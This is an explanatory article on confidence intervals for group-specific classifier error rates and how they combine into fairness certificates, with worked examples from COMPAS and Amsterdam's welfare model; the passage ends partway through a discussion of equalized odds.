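# Confidence intervals for group error rates and the fairness certificates built on them

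## Group error rates and why a sample leaves them uncertain

A binary classifier is a program that sorts cases into two classes, such as loan applicants who will repay and those who will not, or scans that show a tumour and scans that do not. All classifiers make mistakes, and they may make them more often for women than for men, or for one ethnic group than for another. Researchers, journalists and public bodies check for this by computing the classifier's error rates for each group and comparing them. This is usually called a group fairness audit.

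An audit almost always relies on a sample. The auditor sees how the classifier treated hundreds or thousands of people whose true outcomes are on record, and must draw a conclusion about the whole population on which it will be used. From the sample, the auditor can compute a confidence interval, which gives a range for each group's error rate. Issuing a fairness certificate means making a stronger claim, that the groups' error rates differ by no more than a limit fixed beforehand, using a procedure with a known cap on how often it can be wrong.

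### Four rates and their denominators

Y is a person's true label (1 if the person has the outcome in question, 0 if not), Ŷ is the classifier's prediction, and G is the person's group. Each labelled member of a group is a true positive (TP) if Y = 1 and Ŷ = 1, a false positive (FP) if Y = 0 and Ŷ = 1, a false negative (FN) if Y = 1 and Ŷ = 0, or a true negative (TN) if Y = 0 and Ŷ = 0. The counts of these four types make up the group's confusion matrix.

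A group-conditional rate is the probability of an outcome among members of one group, sometimes limited to those who meet a further condition. The false positive rate of group g, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = g), is the probability of a positive prediction for a member whose true label is 0. The false negative rate is P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, G = g), and the true positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = g), is one minus the false negative rate. The positive prediction rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | G = g), is the probability of a positive prediction among all members of the group, whatever their true labels.

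ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* provides a well-known set of counts. COMPAS is a commercial score that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. ProPublica followed 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, for two years, treating any score above "low" as a positive prediction and a new offense as a positive label.

| Rate | Estimate from the counts | Who is in the denominator | Black defendants | White defendants |
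|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | members with label 0 | 805 / 1,795 = 44.8% | 349 / 1,488 = 23.5% |
| False negative rate | FN / (FN + TP) | members with label 1 | 532 / 1,901 = 28.0% | 461 / 966 = 47.7% |
| True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | members with label 1 | 1,369 / 1,901 = 72.0% | 505 / 966 = 52.3% |
| Positive prediction rate | (TP + FP) / all four cells | all members | 2,174 / 3,696 = 58.8% | 854 / 2,454 = 34.8% |

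*De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) writes all such rates in the same form. One yes-or-no variable marks who belongs in the denominator, and a second marks which of those people have the outcome of interest. Changing the first variable gives a different rate and sometimes leads to a very different conclusion about fairness.

The size and direction of the difference between groups can depend on which error rate is used, as they did for Amsterdam's model for selecting welfare applications to investigate. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the original model had a false positive rate of 43.88% for non-Dutch applicants and 25.86% for Dutch ones, a difference of 18 points. The city had chosen to equalise a different measure, the number of wrongly flagged people divided by everyone in the group. On that measure, the same counts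 gave 17.68% and 13.70%, a difference of 4 points. Among only the applicants the model flagged, the difference reversed direction, with 33.33% of non-Dutch applicants and 39.60% of Dutch applicants wrongly flagged. If the limit on the difference had been 10 points, the model would have passed on the city's measure and failed on the false positive rate.

### The denominator is the sample size

The denominator also determines how much data goes into a rate. ProPublica's dataset has 7,214 people, but the false positive rate for white defendants uses only the 1,488 who did not reoffend, about a fifth of the dataset, and leaves out the 966 who did.

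*A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) lists the large-sample variance of each estimate, a measure of how much it varies from sample to sample. For a false positive rate r in a group of n people, of whom a fraction q have label 0, the variance is r(1 − r)/(nq), where nq is the expected number of members with label 0. In the paper's worked example, an income-prediction model built on US census survey data, an audit of true positive rates needed about 1.6 times as many people as an audit of positive prediction rates.

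Dividing a sample by group and then by label can leave very few people from whom to estimate an error rate. Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020), in *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?*, simulated a population in which the smaller group made up 20% of the data, 20% of each group had a positive label, and the groups' true positive rates were 95% and 90%. They found that an auditor would need at least 96,000 labelled people for a 95% chance of estimating that 5-point difference to within 1 point. The sample has to be this large because only 20% of 20% of those people, or 3,840, would belong to the smaller group and have a positive label.

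Labelling is often the slowest part of a fairness audit. The auditor can compute the positive prediction rate just by running the classifier, but each error rate also requires someone to establish the true label for each person. Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, cite figures of 2 to 15 minutes to annotate one medical image. Medical audits therefore tend to use small labelled samples, with the fewest labels for the smallest group.

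### Fairness criteria as statements about gaps

The gap is the absolute difference between two groups' population rates. Each of the common criteria of group fairness requires one or more gaps to be zero:

- Demographic parity requires a zero gap in the positive prediction rate.
- Equal opportunity requires a zero gap in the true positive rate, and so in the false negative rate as well.
- Equalized odds requires zero gaps in both the true positive rate and the false positive rate.

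Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equal opportunity and equalized odds because they thought demographic parity was flawed. A lender could satisfy parity by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from another, as long as it accepted the same percentage of each group. Parity can also rule out a perfect classifier. In ProPublica's data, 51.4% of black defendants and 39.4% of white defendants reoffended, so a perfect classifier would give black defendants positive predictions at a rate 12 percentage points higher, with no gap in either error rate. Gao and Gronsbell also list a criterion that compares only false positive rates, called predictive equality.

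Almost no real classifier has a gap of exactly zero, so an auditor needs a tolerance, ε, which is the largest gap that still counts as fair. Choosing ε is a judgement about the application, and the auditor has to make it before examining the data. Singh and colleagues suggest setting ε to the gap in existing practice, such as a hospital's current standard of care, which they take as the level people already accept.

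### The population rate and its estimate

Hardt and colleagues set sampling error aside. They reasoned that, with two groups of reasonable size, a handful of probabilities describes everything relevant, and a large sample estimates these very accurately. That is a fair simplification for a paper about how to define and achieve fairness, but an auditor with 200 usable cases in the smaller group has to account for sampling error.

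The population rate is the fixed, unknown rate this classifier would show across everyone in the group who meets the condition. The estimate is the corresponding fraction in the sample, and the observed gap is the difference between two such fractions. Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, likewise distinguishes between the bias an auditor estimates from a small annotated sample and the true bias of the population. This distinction is clear only if the classifier is finished before the audit begins, so Gao and Gronsbell require training data independent of the evaluation data and define every rate for the classifier as trained. Held-out data are labelled examples that played no part in training or choosing the model. When the held-out data are also a random sample, chance affects only which people are included.

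Ji and colleagues drew 1,000 random samples of 50, 100 and 200 labelled people from each of four datasets common in fairness research, and compared the estimated difference in true positive rates between groups with its value on the full test set. Many estimates were two or three times too large, or more. A sizeable share had the wrong sign, so an auditor would have named the wrong group as disadvantaged. Taking the absolute value of the difference doesn't remove the error, because two groups with identical population rates will nearly always show some observed gap.

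Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, object that the typical audit compares a single estimate with a threshold and so treats a group of 10 people like a group of 10,000. They split the COMPAS data at random 20 times, retrained a classifier on each split and applied a threshold of 10 percentage points to differences in positive prediction rates. For one small group, the difference exceeded the threshold in roughly half the splits. Some of that instability comes from the retraining, but a test this inconsistent is of little use whatever the cause.

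### What 95% confidence means

A confidence interval consists of two numbers, L and U, that a fixed procedure computes from the sample. Jerzy Neyman, who introduced the idea in the 1930s, judged the procedure by its coverage, the probability over repeated samples that the interval contains the true value. For a population rate r and a 95% procedure, P(L ≤ r ≤ U) = 0.95. *The Bayesian lens and Bayesian blinkers* stresses that r is fixed and the interval is random. The formal definition in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) adds that the probability must hold for every possible value of r. An auditor needs this requirement because the true value isn't known beforehand.

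A procedure's nominal coverage is its stated level, such as 95%, and its actual coverage may be higher or lower. For a rate, the two seldom match exactly because false positives are counted in whole people, so it is sensible to require actual coverage of at least 95%. The remaining 5% is the failure probability, δ, which is the largest allowed probability that the procedure produces a false bound or a false certificate. Both δ and the tolerance ε, the largest acceptable inequality in percentage points, are chosen before the data are seen.

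Suppose an auditor reports a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 38% for a group's false positive rate. The 95% describes the procedure before the data came in. Neyman asked whether that probability carries over to one computed interval, and replied, "The answer is obviously in the negative." The population rate either lies in that range or it does not. Most readers will still take the interval to mean that the rate has a 95% chance of lying between 30% and 38%, a misreading that Morey and colleagues call the fundamental confidence fallacy.

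To take a contrived example, a procedure could draw two observations from a continuous population and report the entire number line as the interval for the mean if the first is larger, and an empty interval otherwise. Its coverage is exactly 50%, yet anyone who sees the result knows whether that interval contains the mean. Sensible procedures for error rates are far less extreme, but the coverage figure alone does not rule out such behaviour.

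Experienced researchers also misread confidence intervals. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, review a survey in which 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a confidence interval. About 2% rejected all six, and experience made no meaningful difference.

*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* explains that assigning a probability to the rate itself requires a prior distribution, which is a further assumption about which values were plausible before the data arrived. The result is a Bayesian credible interval. The same guide says that the 95% coverage of an ordinary confidence interval holds only if every assumption behind the calculation is correct. For an audit, these assumptions include random sampling from the right population and accurate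 labels. When ProPublica's reporters checked 400 randomly chosen cases, they found that 3.75% had matched a person to the wrong records, plus or minus 1.8 percentage points. An interval for a false positive rate does not account for such errors unless the analyst includes them in the calculation.

Morey and colleagues conclude that people should stop using confidence intervals to reason about what is probably true. Their objection is weaker against certificates, because Neyman proposed his intervals as a rule of behaviour with a controlled error rate, and a body that certifies classifiers wants to control the chance of passing one that should fail. But coverage does not give the probability that a particular classifier is fair.

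### A running example

Suppose a classifier flags people for investigation, and an auditor has a held-out random sample with true labels. In the sample, group A has 1,000 members whose true label is 0, and the classifier wrongly flagged 100 of them. Group B has 200 such members, of whom it wrongly flagged 24. The estimated false positive rates are therefore 10% and 12%, an observed gap of 2 percentage points. Before looking at the data, the auditor set the tolerance at ε = 10 percentage points and the failure probability at δ = 0.05.

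The gap of 2 points is well below the threshold of 10, so an audit by threshold would stop here. But one more or one fewer false positive would change group B's estimate by half a point. If group B's population rate were 12%, about 19 in 20 samples of this size would contain between 15 and 33 false positives, so the estimate would fall between 7.5% and 16.5%. For group A, with a population rate of 10% and a sample of 1,000 people, the corresponding range is 8.1% to 11.9%.

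Calculating those ranges requires knowing the population rates. The auditor has only one pair of counts and must work out which pairs of rates could plausibly have produced it. In some of those pairs, the two rates differ by more than 2 points. The auditor must then decide whether a sample of 1,000 people from one group and 200 from the other justifies a certificate that the gap is at most 10 points.

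## Confidence intervals for one group's rate

In the running example, group B has 24 false positives among 200 people. Statisticians have several methods for computing the range of population rates that could plausibly have produced this result. Some methods guarantee their coverage at every sample size, and others only approximate it. The widest of the resulting intervals is more than twice as wide as the narrowest.

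For a rate, the starting point is a simple model of the count. Let n be the number of people in the denominator, k the number of events among them (here, false positives), r the unknown population rate and r̂ = k/n its estimate. If the n people are independent random draws, k behaves like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability r. It follows the binomial distribution:

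P(X = k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] · r^k · (1 − r)^(n − k)

The auditor allows a failure probability of 0.05 for the whole audit. Each of the two groups needs its own interval, and giving each interval a failure probability of 0.025 keeps the chance that either one fails at 5% or less. The intervals in the running example therefore have a confidence level of 97.5%, whereas most published comparisons use 95% intervals. In the formulas below, δ is the failure probability of a single interval, so δ = 0.025 in the example.

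### Clopper–Pearson: inverting the binomial test

C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson described the best-known exact interval in 1934. Their method tests every possible rate against the data and keeps the ones that pass. A rate fails if it would make a count as low as the observed one, or as high, too improbable. With a probability of δ/2 allowed on each side, the lower limit L and the upper limit U are the solutions to these equations:

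P(X ≥ k | r = L) = δ/2
P(X ≤ k | r = U) = δ/2

For group B, k is 24 and δ/2 is 1.25%. If the population rate were 18.1%, a sample of 200 would contain 24 or fewer false positives with probability 1.25%, so 18.1% is the upper limit. If the rate were 7.4%, the sample would contain 24 or more with the same probability, so 7.4% is the lower limit. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Thulin, 2013) gives both limits as quantiles of the beta distribution, a distribution on the range from 0 to 1, so software can compute them without searching over possible rates. The lower limit L is the δ/2 quantile of Beta(k, n − k + 1), and the upper limit U is the 1 − δ/2 quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k).

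The upper limit falls below the true rate r only when the count is so low that, at rate r, the probability of that count or a lower one is under δ/2. All such counts together also have a probability under δ/2. The same argument applies to high counts and the lower limit. The interval therefore misses r with probability at most δ, whatever r is. This coverage guarantee holds at every sample size (a finite-sample guarantee), which is why statisticians call the interval "exact".

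The actual coverage is usually above the stated level because events come in whole numbers. For example, a 95% interval for a group of 20 cases allows at most a 2.5% chance of missing the true rate on each side. If the true rate is 10%, the chance of five or more events is 4.3%, which is too high, and the chance of six or more is 1.1%. The interval therefore lies entirely above 10% only when there are six or more events. It never lies entirely below 10%, because even zero events has a 12.2% chance. In total, the interval misses the true rate 1.1% of the time, so its coverage is 98.9%. Statisticians call an interval conservative when it is wider than its stated confidence level requires.

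### Wald and Wilson: the normal approximation

The two common approximate intervals replace the binomial distribution with a normal one. In a large sample, r̂ is roughly normal around r, with a standard error of √(r(1 − r)/n). The Wald interval, which most introductory textbooks teach, puts r̂ in place of the unknown r in the standard error:

r̂ ± z √(r̂(1 − r̂)/n)

Here z is the number of standard errors set by the confidence level, 1.96 at 95% and 2.24 at 97.5%. For group B, the Wald interval runs from 6.8% to 17.2%.

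Edwin Wilson's interval of 1927 keeps the unknown r in the standard error. It contains every r for which |r̂ − r| ≤ z√(r(1 − r)/n). Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in r, and its two solutions are the limits:

(k + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± [z/(n + z²)] · √(n r̂(1 − r̂) + z²/4)

The midpoint of the Wilson interval lies between r̂ and one half and moves towards r̂ as the sample grows. For group B, the midpoint is 12.9%, and the interval runs from 7.8% to 18.1%. Wald and Wilson intervals both have only an asymptotic guarantee. For any fixed rate between 0 and 1, their coverage approaches the stated level as the sample grows, but it may be lower at a given sample size.

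The Wald interval often misses the true rate when that rate is near 0 or 1, because r̂ determines both the interval's position and its width. A sample with unusually few events gives an estimate that is too low and a standard error that is too small, so the interval's upper limit is too low. With no events, the interval shrinks to the point 0. In the example of 20 cases and a true rate of 10%, this happens in 12.2% of samples, and the Wald interval covers the true rate 87.6% of the time, compared with 95.7% for the Wilson interval. As the true rate approaches 0 with n fixed, nearly every sample contains no events, and the Wald interval's coverage falls towards zero.

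Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, show that the Wilson interval is narrower than the Wald interval whenever r̂ lies between 15% and 85%, yet has better coverage because its centre is better placed. Widening the Wald interval would therefore not be the natural fix. For 95% intervals, they also suggest a shortcut of adding two events and two non-events to the data and then applying the Wald formula. Other statisticians named this the Agresti–Coull interval.

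### Published coverage figures

The Wald interval's coverage can fall below its nominal level even when the sample is large and the rate is not extreme, conditions in which many users assume it is safe. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) shows this by computing the exact coverage. With 100 cases, a nominal 95% interval has coverage of 95.2% if the population rate is 10.6%, but 91.1% if the rate is 10.7%. Nearly all of the drop comes from samples with six events, because their interval ends at 10.65% and so contains the first rate but not the second.

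Larger samples don't reliably improve coverage. For a true rate of 0.5%, Brown and colleagues found that coverage climbs to 94.5% at 591 cases and then drops to 79.2% at 592. A sample of that size has exactly one event about 15% of the time. The interval for one event ends just above 0.5% at 591 cases and just below it at 592, so at 592 it misses the true rate.

Textbooks often permit the Wald interval when the expected numbers of events and non-events are both at least 5. Under that rule, its coverage can still fall to 87.5% in large samples. With 20 cases and a nominal level of 99%, the Wald interval's coverage is below 99% for every true rate and averages 88.3%.

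Agresti and Coull compared all three nominal 95% intervals by averaging each interval's coverage over rates from 0 to 1, with all rates weighted equally.

| Cases | Clopper–Pearson | Wilson | Wald |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.0% | 95.5% | 64.1% |
| 15 | 98.0% | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| 30 | 97.3% | 95.2% | 87.5% |
| 50 | 96.9% | 95.2% | 90.1% |
| 100 | 96.5% | 95.1% | 92.2% |

The Wilson interval's coverage can fall well below these averages when the true rate is very low. With 100 cases, the interval for one event starts at 0.176%. If the true rate is just below that, only a sample with no events gives an interval that contains it, so coverage is 83.8%, the probability of such a sample. As n grows, this dip in coverage moves closer to 0 but gets no shallower. With 100 cases, coverage is below 90% for only 0.2% of all possible rates, but an auditor who studies rare errors may be working in that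 range.

### Whether exact intervals are worth their width

Agresti and Coull argue that most practitioners read "95% confidence" as a statement about average performance over many problems. On that reading, an interval that typically covers the true rate about 95% of the time is better than one that guarantees at least 95% coverage but typically has 98% or 99%. Brown and colleagues agree and call Clopper–Pearson "wastefully conservative". They recommend the Wilson interval or the Bayesian Jeffreys interval for samples of 40 or fewer, and the Agresti–Coull interval for larger ones.

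The journal printed their article with comments from other statisticians, several of whom objected. George Casella wrote that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%!" Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta thought that if an interval can't have exactly the stated coverage, too much is better than too little. They favoured exact intervals that are shorter than Clopper–Pearson and that, with 25 cases, were at most 2.5 percentage points wider than the Jeffreys interval. Brown and colleagues replied that a difference of 8% to 10% in average length is not negligible. They added that most statistical models are only approximately true, so a strict guarantee of coverage is more precise than the model justifies, though they granted that the binomial model is sometimes an exception.

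Thulin later calculated that the exact Clopper–Pearson interval is, on average, longer than a Wilson, Jeffreys or Agresti–Coull interval by about 1/n, almost regardless of the rate or the confidence level. The difference is 0.1 percentage points for group A and 0.5 for group B. An auditor who wants an interval that averages 5 percentage points in length needs about 40 more cases with Clopper–Pearson than with Jeffreys. Thulin also notes that some regulators require exact intervals.

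The case for Clopper–Pearson is stronger for a fairness certificate. The auditor examines one classifier with one unknown rate and promises that the procedure fails with probability at most δ. Good average coverage over many possible rates can't support that promise, because coverage at the classifier's actual rate may be lower. The failure rate at each end of the interval also matters, because an upper bound on the gap uses the upper end of one group's interval and the lower end of the other's. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that errors at the two ends of a two-sided interval such as Wilson's can offset each other. The total can be close to 5% while one end fails noticeably more than 2.5% of the time. Clopper–Pearson limits the failure probability at each end to δ/2. Their point about approximate models applies to audits, where sampling and labels are never perfect, but those imperfections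 add to any shortfall in the interval's own coverage.

An auditor could also choose a shorter exact interval. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) lists two that refine Clopper–Pearson and keep its guarantee, the Blyth–Still–Casella and Blaker intervals. Thulin explains that both have odd properties. The 90% Blyth–Still–Casella interval does not always lie inside the 95% one, so raising the confidence level can move one of the limits inwards. The Blaker interval sometimes consists of two separate pieces.

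In recent work on AI models, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against normal-approximation intervals for language model tests with fewer than a few hundred data points, and describes Clopper–Pearson as exact but often wider. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) uses Clopper–Pearson for its error bars because Wald and Wilson intervals tend to under-cover when nearly all or nearly none of the trials succeed.

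### Hoeffding's inequality

Wassily Hoeffding's inequality of 1963 does not depend on the binomial distribution. It requires only that the draws are independent and that every outcome lies between 0 and 1. The proof starts with the probability that the estimate falls short of the true rate by t or more. For any positive number s, the shortfall r − r̂ is at least t exactly when e^(sn(r − r̂)) is at least e^(snt). By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches a given value with probability at most its mean divided by that value. Because the draws are independent, the mean of e^(sn(r − r̂)) splits into n factors, one for each person. Each factor is at most e^(s²/8), because an outcome between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4. The probability is therefore at most e^(−snt + ns²/8). The best choice of s is 4t, which gives:

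P(r − r̂ ≥ t) ≤ e^(−2nt²)

The same bound holds for an estimate that is too high. Setting the sum of the two bounds, 2e^(−2nt²), equal to δ and solving for t gives the half-width of the interval:

t = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

At 97.5% confidence, ln(2/δ) is ln 80, or 4.38. The half-width of Hoeffding's interval is 4.7 points for group A and 10.5 points for group B, so group B's interval runs from 1.5% to 22.5%. The auditor would need about 756 labelled cases from group B to make Hoeffding's interval as narrow as the Clopper–Pearson interval is with 200.

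Most of the extra width comes from Hoeffding's interval using 1/4 as the variance at every rate. A yes-or-no outcome with rate r has a variance of r(1 − r), which reaches 1/4 only when the rate is 50%. At group B's estimated rate of 12%, the variance is 0.106, less than half as much. Hoeffding's interval is as wide for a rate of 2% as for a rate of 50%. Even at 50%, it is about a third wider than the normal approximation.

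Its half-width depends only on n and δ, so an auditor can work it out before collecting any data and can easily solve the formula for the required sample size. It also applies to outcomes other than yes or no, such as a score between 0 and 1 for the seriousness of a mistake, which the Clopper–Pearson interval does not cover. *Exact, narrow and fast* (2026) recommends another exact option, the Gaffke interval, for averages of outcomes that take a limited set of values. When the only values are 0 and 1, it is identical to Clopper–Pearson.

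### Empirical Bernstein bounds

Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, set out to remove the drawback that Hoeffding's interval is equally wide for outcomes that vary a lot and outcomes that hardly vary. An older result, Bennett's inequality, already gives a narrower bound when the variance is small, but to use it one has to know the population variance. Maurer and Pontil replace this with the sample variance V. With probability at least 1 − δ,

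r − r̂ ≤ √(2V ln(2/δ) / n) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

For a yes-or-no outcome, V is n r̂(1 − r̂)/(n − 1). The second term comes mainly from having to estimate the variance. The proof uses Bennett's inequality for the rate and a separate bound on how far the sample variance can understate the true one. Each is allowed a failure probability of δ/2, which is why the formula contains ln(2/δ) instead of ln(1/δ). The bound is one-sided, so a two-sided 97.5% interval needs a failure probability of 0.0125 on each side.

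The half-width is 4.2 points for group A, slightly smaller than Hoeffding's 4.7, but 13.3 points for group B, larger than Hoeffding's 10.5. Group B's first term is only 7.3 points, but the second adds 6.0. The second term shrinks as 1/n, faster than the first, which shrinks as 1/√n, so the method compares better with Hoeffding in larger samples. At an estimated rate of 12%, its interval becomes narrower than Hoeffding's at roughly 700 cases, but at rates near 50% it never does.

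For a plain error rate, the empirical Bernstein interval has little advantage over Clopper–Pearson. The count k determines the sample variance, so an interval computed directly from the binomial distribution already reflects it. The Bernstein interval is more useful for outcomes with many possible values, where two samples can have the same mean and very different variances.

| Interval at 97.5% | Guarantee | Group A (100 of 1,000) | Group B (24 of 200) |
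|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | asymptotic | 7.9% to 12.1% | 6.8% to 17.2% |
| Wilson | asymptotic | 8.1% to 12.3% | 7.8% to 18.1% |
| Clopper–Pearson | finite-sample | 8.0% to 12.3% | 7.4% to 18.1% |
| Empirical Bernstein | finite-sample | 5.8% to 14.2% | 0% to 25.3% |
| Hoeffding | finite-sample | 5.3% to 14.7% | 1.5% to 22.5% |

With 1,000 cases, the first three intervals are nearly the same. With 200 cases, their lower ends differ by about a percentage point. At that size, the Clopper–Pearson interval, which has a finite-sample guarantee, is 10.8 points wide, and the Wilson interval is 10.3 points wide. Hoeffding's interval for group B is 20.9 points wide.

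### No errors in 300 cases

The methods differ most when the sample contains no errors. Suppose a classifier makes no false positives among 300 people whose true label is 0. The estimated false positive rate is 0%, and the auditor wants a 95% upper bound. The auditor needs no lower bound, so the whole 5% failure probability can go to the upper side.

If the population rate is r, the probability of no events in 300 independent cases is (1 − r)^300. The exact 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability equals 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.99%. For small r, (1 − r)^n is close to e^(−nr), so the bound is close to ln(20)/n. Because ln 20 is 2.996, the 95% upper bound after n cases with no events is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. For 300 cases, this gives 1%. The rule works well for samples larger than about 30. A two-sided 95% interval allows only 2.5% on the upper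 side, and Agresti and Coull give its upper bound as 3.69/n, or 1.2% for 300 cases.

Hoeffding's one-sided bound is √(ln(20)/600), or 7.1%, about seven times the exact bound. If the rate were 7.1%, the auditor would expect 21 false positives in 300 cases, and the chance of seeing none would be about 3 in 10 billion. Hoeffding's interval still includes such rates because its formula allows for a variance of 1/4, while the variance at a rate of 1% is about 0.01. The exact bound also falls in proportion to 1/n, while Hoeffding's falls in proportion to 1/√n, so Hoeffding's bound would reach 1% only after about 15,000 cases without an error.

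The loss comes from simplifying the inequality. Hoeffding's 1963 paper also contains a stronger form that depends on the rate itself. For a sample with no events, this form reduces to (1 − r)^n and gives the same 1% as the exact method. The empirical Bernstein bound falls in between, at 2.9%. The sample variance is 0, so only the bound's second term remains.

The approximate methods instead give upper bounds that are too low too often. The Wald bound is 0%, which would mean that the classifier can never make this mistake. The one-sided Wilson bound is 0.89%, slightly below the exact one. If the true rate were just above 0.89%, 6.8% of samples would contain no events, and the bound would be too low in all of them, exceeding the permitted 5% failure rate. Thulin leaves the one-sided Wald and Wilson bounds out of his comparison because they perform so poorly.

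### Conditions for a valid interval

The finite-sample guarantees apply to an audit only if its data meet several conditions.

The draws must be independent. Suppose group B's 200 cases are really 100 people who each appear twice, and the classifier treats both records alike. The sample then has information about only 100 people, so the correct Hoeffding half-width is 14.8 points instead of 10.5. Including several members of one household, or several patients of one doctor, can cause a milder version of this problem. Some methods allow the probability of an event to differ between draws. Hoeffding's inequality and the bound that Maurer and Pontil prove both hold for independent draws with different probabilities, and the interval then covers the average of those probabilities. If an auditor takes 50 cases from each of four offices of very different sizes, this average may not be the rate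 for the whole population.

The classifier must be fixed before anyone looks at the audit data. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of a classifier that assigns each person the label of the most similar person in its training data. It makes no errors on the training data, since each person is most similar to themselves, but it will make errors on new people. The same problem arises when developers compare two models on a test set and keep the better one. They have used the test set to choose the model, so the model's measured error rate on that set is biased downwards.

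The bias can be large. Suppose a developer compares 20 candidate models on group B's 200 cases, and each has a population false positive rate of 12%. If the models' errors were unrelated, the lowest of the 20 estimates would typically be near 8%. An auditor can correct for this selection if the list of candidates was fixed before the data came in. Maurer and Pontil give a version of Hoeffding's inequality that divides the failure probability by the number of models, so that it holds for every model on a finite list at once. For 20 candidates, group B's half-width rises from 10.5 to 13.6 points. Auditing on held-out data is simpler.

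With an ordinary interval, the auditor must also choose the sample size without looking at the results. Someone who recomputes the interval after each new case and stops when it looks favourable has many chances to be wrong. Stopping this way requires intervals that are valid at every possible stopping time.

The labels and the recorded group membership must be correct. Suppose 4% of the people in group B labeled 0 should be labeled 1, and the classifier flags 70% of them. If it also flags 12% of those correctly labeled 0, the measured rate will settle around 0.96 × 12% + 0.04 × 70%, or 14.3%. A larger sample only narrows the interval around the wrong number. Mistakes about group membership mix the groups' rates in a similar way. If a tenth of the people recorded in group B belonged to group A, with its rate of 10%, the measured rate for group B would be 11.8% instead of 12%, and the groups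 would look more alike than they are.

One apparent problem turns out to be harmless. The formulas treat n as a fixed number, but an auditor who draws people at random from the whole population does not decide how many will belong to group B and have a true label of 0. In the running example that number came out at 200, and another sample might have contained 185 or 220. Let N stand for this random denominator. Once the labels and groups of everyone in the sample are known, N is known too. Each of the N people still has the same probability r of a false positive, independently of the others. So for any particular value n, the count of false positives follows a binomial distribution with n cases and rate r, and the interval covers r with probability at least 1 − δ. The overall coverage is an average over the possible values of N:

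P(interval covers r) = Σ P(N = n) · P(interval covers r | N = n) ≥ 1 − δ

If N is 0, the auditor reports the interval from 0% to 100%, which is certain to contain the rate. The auditor should use the actual denominator in the formulas, not the expected one.

This argument works because the denominator depends only on labels and groups. It fails if the denominator also depends on the classifier's predictions. An auditor who kept sampling until they found 24 false positives would have a fixed k and a random n, so the binomial formulas would no longer apply. More commonly, an agency checks the true outcome mainly for people the classifier has flagged. Flagged people then make up too much of the denominator, and the estimated false positive rate is too high at any sample size.

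## From intervals on rates to a bound on the gap between groups

In the running example, the Clopper–Pearson intervals are 8.0% to 12.3% for group A's false positive rate and 7.4% to 18.1% for group B's. The auditor uses them to calculate the certified bound, an upper limit on how far apart the two population rates could be, and compares it with the tolerance of 10 percentage points. The same data can give a bound above or below the tolerance, depending on how the auditor calculates it.

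### Subtracting one interval from another

Suppose both intervals contain their true rates. The rates are then furthest apart when one is at the top of its interval and the other at the bottom. If group B's rate is 18.1% and group A's is 8.0%, the gap is 10.1 points. In the other direction, with group A at 12.3% and group B at 7.4%, it is about 5 points. The certified bound is the larger of the two:

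certified bound = max(U_B − L_A, U_A − L_B)

This bound can be wrong only if at least one of the two intervals misses its true rate. Each interval misses with probability at most 2.5%, so by the union bound, the certified bound is wrong with probability at most 2.5% + 2.5% = 5%.

Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024) describe a general form of the procedure in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*. They write a fairness measure as a sum of m group averages, some with a minus sign, and compute an interval for each average with failure probability δ/m. They then add the intervals and take the absolute value of the result. In the running example, the difference between group B's rate and group A's lies between about −5 and 10.1 points, so the gap lies between 0 and 10.1.

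Taufiq and colleagues warn that this may give wider intervals than necessary. With only two groups, the union bound adds little of the extra width. If the two samples are independent and each interval fails exactly 2.5% of the time, the chance that at least one fails is 4.94%, barely less than the bound of 5%. Most of the extra width comes from subtracting one interval from the other, which allows for an unusually high estimate in group A together with an unusually low one in group B. Independent samples seldom produce both.

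### Equalized odds and the largest of many gaps

The same kind of calculation, called interval arithmetic, works for any fairness measure built from rates. To find the upper limit of a sum, the auditor adds the upper limits of its parts. For the larger of two gaps, the auditor takes the larger of their upper limits.

With two groups, equalized odds involves four rates, and the usual method gives each an interval with failure probability δ/4. In ProPublica's COMPAS data, the observed gaps between black and white defendants are 21.4 points in false positive rates and 19.7 points in true positive rates. If we treat the defendants as a random sample and set δ = 0.05, four Clopper–Pearson intervals, each at 98.75% confidence, give upper bounds of 27.1 and 26.4 points on these gaps, so the certified bound on the larger gap is 27.1 points.

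Replacing the two gaps with one number can hide large differences between groups. *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?* suggests handling equalized odds with a cost of 1 for any wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one. Averaged over a group, that cost is the group's overall error rate, in which the two kinds of error can offset each other. In ProPublica's data, the classifier was wrong about 36.2% of black defendants and 33.0% of white defendants, a difference of about 3 points, although the gaps in false positive and false negative rates are each around 20 points.

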